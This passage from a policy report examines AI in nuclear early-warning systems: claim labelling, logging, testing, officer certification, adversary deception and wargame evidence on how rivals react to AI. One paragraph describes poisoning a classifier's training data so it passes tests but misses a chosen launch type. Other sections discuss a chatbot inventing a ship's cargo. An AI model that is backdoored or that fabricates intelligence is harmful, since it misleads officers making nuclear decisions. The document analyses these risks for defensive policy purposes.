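Labelling AI-derived claims would probably have helped in the ship case, because officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they investigated. But a label on the whole report would soon lose its value. If AI helped write most reports, officers would see the same warning whether the AI had corrected a spelling mistake or invented a cargo. The label should therefore go on the claim itself, for example "cargo identified by a chatbot, not checked against the manifest".

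A label also works only if readers act on it. Wharton researchers found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The West Point cadets, by contrast, paid attention to how an adviser was labelled. A rule against using unchecked claims to justify an operation would be safer than a label alone.

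Logs would make it easier to find the source of a mistake. For a chatbot, a useful log would include the question, the retrieved documents, the model version and the full answer. In the ship case, an official could have checked the log to see whether any document described nuclear components. For missile warning, engineers could run the saved sensor data through the same version of the software to see whether the error happened again.

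But a log records an opaque model's inputs and outputs, not necessarily the reasons for those outputs. It also can't prevent a mistake if nobody reads it in time. In Minab, the record that might have saved the school existed for years in a system not connected to the target database. The 2026 act set up a working group to "expand data interoperability" across the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Connecting more systems would help corrections reach everyone who needs them, but it would also spread false claims further.

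Independent testing would give commanders evidence that did not come from the supplier or from the office that wanted the software. The Senate committee's draft assigns this testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The office could hardly take on difficult new work after such a cut, and testers of nuclear warning systems would need access to some of the government's most secret data.

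Testing the model would not be enough, because the failure in the ship case also involved an analyst, a report format and the officers who trusted it. Testers would need to give a whole team a plausible but false claim and see where someone stopped it. Even a well-tested chatbot can cause trouble when an analyst uses it for a task it wasn't tested on.

If a named officer had to certify the software, it would be harder for everyone to assume that someone else had approved it. The officer would sign for a particular version and a particular use, list the software's known weaknesses, and withdraw approval if the supplier changed it. The signature would mean that the officer had seen the test results and accepted the remaining risk, not that the model was guaranteed to be right. The officer should not work for the command that wants the tool, and would need the power to refuse approval, because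 an officer without that power would mainly be there to take the blame.

Naming one officer must not release everyone else from responsibility. A duty officer should still have to report that the radar shows nothing, even if the software has a valid certificate. Fail-safe reviews could check whether certifying officers had ever refused or withdrawn a certificate, since one who never had might be approving systems automatically.

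Incident reports to Congress would reveal near misses before they became disasters. The Senate draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The ship case instead became public months later, through anonymous sources. Warner, Reed and Coons then asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and Minab, and to look for other serious undisclosed failures. Their letter cited press reports, perhaps because the Pentagon had not told them about the ship, or because they could not mention a secret briefing.

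Hart and Goldwater's report on the false alarms of 1980 is a good precedent. A modern version could tell Congress, in secret where necessary, how often AI produced false warnings, how far up the chain of command each one went and who caught it. The rule for reporting errors would need a clear threshold, such as any AI error that reached a threat conference or led forces to prepare for action. It would also need to protect people who promptly reported their own mistakes. Otherwise, analysts might correct the record quietly and leave the next crew to discover the same fault.

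## How adversaries might exploit or misread AI in warning systems

The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 and the mistaken report about the Chinese ship were accidental. An adversary could cause such an error on purpose by feeding false information to warning software or to the people who use it. It could also increase the danger without interfering with the system if it overestimated American AI, mistook a better warning system for preparation for a first strike, or rushed to install a poorly tested system of its own.

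### False signals and false intelligence

An adversary could use false signals to make warning software report an attack that is not happening, or corrupt its data so that it misses a real one. The corruption might happen years before a crisis. If someone tampered with a classifier's training examples, the classifier could pass ordinary tests and fail only on the kind of launch the attacker chose.

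A nuclear-armed state would usually gain more from hiding an attack than from faking one, because a faked attack could bring real retaliation. A third party that wanted two of its enemies to fight would have the opposite incentive. A state planning an attack might also cause repeated minor false alarms, since a crew that had dismissed twenty of them might also dismiss a real warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that a military that trusted its software completely might cut the number of watch officers, leaving fewer people to notice the deception.

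Separate sensors also make deception harder, because an adversary would have to fool the satellites and the radars at the same time, in matching ways. Running both feeds through one AI model would weaken this protection too.

Adversaries could bypass the sensors by aiming false intelligence directly at leaders. Some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that a president might receive faked audio or video of a trusted person through an unsecured channel. The fake might persuade the president to retaliate against an attack that had not happened, to disbelieve a real one, or to doubt that American forces were ready or loyal enough to respond. It could work even if an investigation would expose it, because the president would have only a few minutes to decide.

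Shanahan adds that adversaries could use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the indicators analysts rely on for strategic warning. Suppose a fake video showed a Russian general ordering his missile units to disperse, and hundreds of accounts reposted it. Software that counted each post as a separate report would treat one forgery as overwhelming evidence. Given a day, an analyst could probably trace the posts to a single source.

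An adversary might also target the crews. Shaw and colleagues describe how commercial data from phones and apps could help a foreign government identify people with nuclear duties, then harass, distract or mislead many of them at once. This would weaken the human check that most proposals for AI in warning depend on.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to make it easier to plant false data in an enemy's systems than to detect it, according to Shaw and colleagues. If he is right, the effect on nuclear stability would be mixed, because deception could ruin a warning system but could also protect a country's missiles. An enemy hoping to destroy them all would have to tell real launchers from decoys.

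As one defence, Shaw and colleagues suggest keeping a cryptographic record of exactly which data trained a model. The record would expose later tampering, but not data that was already false when engineers collected it.

### Crisis games about a rival's AI

Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising. Rivals could easily think American nuclear AI is more advanced than it is. For example, a Chinese analyst who had read Correll's August speech but not Scharre and Depp might overestimate the Pentagon's progress.

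CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on how knowledge of a rival's AI affects decisions. In early 2023, the think tank ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew about Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how it used AI in its decisions.

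The organisers scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated in each of three rounds. By the last round, it had struck Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons.

| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-round responses at the mildest of six levels | 10 | 4 | Not in overall severity |
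| First-round responses at the third level | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Not in overall severity |
| Players' estimates of nuclear escalation risk, rounds two and three | Similar | Similar | No |
| Military response in round three | Limited strikes | More aggressive strikes, still non-nuclear | Yes |

Players who did not understand Purple's AI wanted a stronger conventional response to make up for what they did not know. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that hitting harder might end the fighting sooner. The informed group chose limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple's leaders and their algorithms a way out of the conflict.

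CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but its games cannot establish this. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games did not test whether a rival with AI is more dangerous than one without it. With so few players, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The one significant result could also be a false positive, because CSIS reported at least six comparisons. If these were independent, testing them at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

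In the discussions, players in the informed group wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, even though they realised that Purple's AI-assisted warning system might not be able to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They were confident partly because they thought software trained on past events would rate war as unlikely, since wars are rare. That tendency could also make the software fail to flag real preparations for an attack.

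### A cyber weapon that made teams overconfident

A much larger experiment tested what happens when one side thinks it can disable the other's nuclear command system. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame played in several countries by 580 people in 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

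Teams first faced an uprising that a neighbour had stirred up in a border region, then a full invasion by the same neighbour, which was considering using nuclear weapons first. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long, and some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
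| --- | --- | --- |
| Had the cyber weapon, with its own system secure | 41% | 21% |
| Had the weapon but was also vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable and had no weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In this game, players' confidence in the weapon was more dangerous than their fear of the vulnerability. The descriptions of the two contained almost the same caveats, but players tended to play up the weapon and play down the vulnerability. In the second crisis, 82 percent of the teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that had the weapon and were also vulnerable. More than 30 percent of the teams without the weapon still planned such an attack. Nineteen teams planned to combine it with other kinds of attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

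The vulnerable teams were more restrained, partly because they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work. But many looked for workarounds that carried their own risks, such as authorizing lower-ranking commanders to launch or automating retaliation. One team planned to let commanders retaliate after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed.

No team in this game had an AI tool, so applying its results to AI is an inference. Officers might become similarly overconfident if they believed they could reliably mislead a rival's warning software, or if their own AI seemed to have found all the rival's missile launchers. A government that discovered a weakness in its own warning AI might hold back at first but then loosen its control over nuclear weapons to compensate.

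The percentages should not be taken as predictions. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and at most ten teams used nuclear weapons.

Uncertainty made CSIS's players more aggressive but made the vulnerable teams in the other experiment more cautious. This may be because they were unsure about different things. CSIS's players did not understand the rival's system but could still rely on their own forces, whereas the vulnerable teams could not rely on theirs.

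### The same AI can find nuclear forces

Software that recognises a missile launcher in a satellite image can warn that an adversary is dispersing its forces, but it can also help to destroy them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding such launchers. At sea, a US Office of Naval Research programme, Task Force Ocean, sought to train AI to track targets better than people can.

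Warning and targeting require different information. For warning, it may be enough to know that thirty launchers left their bases this morning. To destroy them, an attacker needs to know where each one is now. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would move 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight. Continuous tracking, combined with weapons close enough to strike before the launchers move far, is therefore much more threatening than an occasional photograph. But a rival that sees more American satellites overhead cannot tell whether the software behind them is for warning or targeting.

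Destroying every nuclear weapon that could strike back would still be extremely hard. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to do several things at once, including preventing a launch on warning, tracking and sinking submarines within minutes, and finding the mobile launchers. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, because the ocean is vast and noisy and defenders on land can use tunnels, camouflage and decoys.

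Even if AI gave an attacker a 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, the attacker would find all of them only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). On average, five would survive, each able to destroy at least one city. But the defender would not know the attacker's success rate and might fear it was 99.9 percent, which would let the attacker find all 100 launchers about nine times in ten.

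Faster science could make that fear more reasonable. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. They offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. They also found deep uncertainty among the senior security experts they interviewed.

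### Left-of-launch operations

A rival has more reason to worry when a country improving its warning systems also plans left-of-launch operations, which stop missiles before they take off. According to The New Republic, the term seems to have first appeared in public in a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. The magazine's 2026 reporting connects the term to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

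The official case for Golden Dome is defensive. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, Guetlein (2026) told senators that the shield would make adversaries doubt that an attack could succeed and would "expand decision space" if deterrence failed. His statement does not mention attacking missiles before launch, but he told the Washington Examiner that "left of launch counterattacks" would be part of the system, according to The New Republic. A speaker at an event recorded in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* listed warning and left-of-launch options together as ways to stop threats before they reached the United States. Senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

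A Russian or Chinese planner who saw Golden Dome as a possible first-strike system would therefore have some grounds for doing so. Both governments objected to its left-of-launch weapons in the *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), though they did not mention AI as part of the threat. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that rivals will react to what the shield might become as well as to what it can do now. They think it could be both useless against a large attack and dangerous. They expect that interceptors able to hit missiles just after launch would make crises "faster, more automated, more mistake-prone".

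In June 2025 Ukraine used drones launched from trucks to attack five Russian air bases, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack on nuclear forces need not start a nuclear war. But bombers are only part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, and an attack that seemed aimed at all of its missiles might bring a different response.

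### Rushing to match a rival

American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that when one country gains an AI advantage, its rivals may hurry to catch up, which could start a destabilising arms race. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), which the American research organisation CNA wrote for the State Department, says the United States, Russia and China are likely to explore nuclear uses of AI as each looks for an advantage. It adds that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk.

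In warning systems, the main danger is that militaries will skip tests. A general who believes, even wrongly, that a rival's AI can detect an attack in seconds may accept software that has never gone through a crisis exercise. If American commanders exaggerated their progress in speeches to win funding, Chinese commanders could cite those speeches in their own funding requests, and each side's purchases would then seem to justify the other's.

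There are reasons to doubt that countries would be so careless. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that militaries want systems that work, and that the American military has adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to validate. But the pressure may be greater on a government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons, and it might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch.

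A rival can also respond to AI without using AI itself. FPRI describes building more nuclear weapons as one way to offset better tracking of mobile missiles. Missile defence offers a precedent. Lamb and Grego recall that in 2018 President Putin presented Russia's new delivery systems as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but the systems were designed to get past defences, which is at least consistent with his explanation.

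### When better warning reassures both sides

Supporters of AI in warning reply that governments are most dangerous when they fear a surprise attack. Shaw and colleagues report that more accurate and timely warning could make leaders feel more secure and give them more opportunities to de-escalate. A rival benefits too, because it is less likely to face retaliation for an attack it didn't launch.

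How far this holds depends on what the upgrade does:

| American upgrade | What Washington learns | What a rival could reasonably fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms about launches | Whether missiles are in the air | Little, unless Washington also plans to launch sooner |
| Better detection of launchers leaving their bases | Whether an attack may be coming | An American strike before the rest disperse |
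| Continuous tracking of each launcher | Where to aim | The loss of its ability to retaliate |
| Tracking linked to left-of-launch weapons | When and where to strike | An attack set off by a mistaken forecast |

The reply is strongest for the first upgrade, if both countries have enough weapons that would survive an attack. A president who trusts the warning system and knows that American submarines can retaliate later has little reason to act on an ambiguous signal. The reply is weakest for the last upgrade, which could give a rival reason to fire its missiles before losing them.

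More accurate warning for the rival would also help, but attacking its warning systems early in a conventional war would remove that benefit. Some of CSIS's players worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on outdated information.

### What would settle the matter

The staged attacks proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' memo would provide the best evidence about deception. Evaluators would need to count how often the attacks caused a false alarm or hid a launch, and how often the crew noticed.

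The most useful evidence on perception and rivalry would come from repeated games with officials from several countries. CSIS wants more players from outside the United States and more versions of the rival's AI, including a version of the game in which the rival has no AI. Organisers could also vary whether the AI only detects launches or tracks launchers too, and whether the rival has left-of-launch weapons. They would need many more players. For example, if not knowing about a rival's AI raised the share of aggressive responses from 30 to 50 percent, a game would need about 93 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. That is more than six times the number of players CSIS had. If people decided in teams, each team would count as one decision.

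Serving Russian or Chinese officers might only repeat official positions in front of Americans. To avoid this, organisers could recruit retired officers, who may speak more freely, or each country could run the same game at home and share only the totals. Repeating the games every few years would show whether reactions changed as officials gained experience with AI.

If players from all the countries stayed calm when a rival improved its launch detection but put their forces on alert when it began tracking launchers, governments would have a strong reason to keep the two kinds of system visibly separate. If players reacted just as badly to both, separating the systems would do little to reassure a rival, and even a purely defensive upgrade could make a crisis more dangerous.
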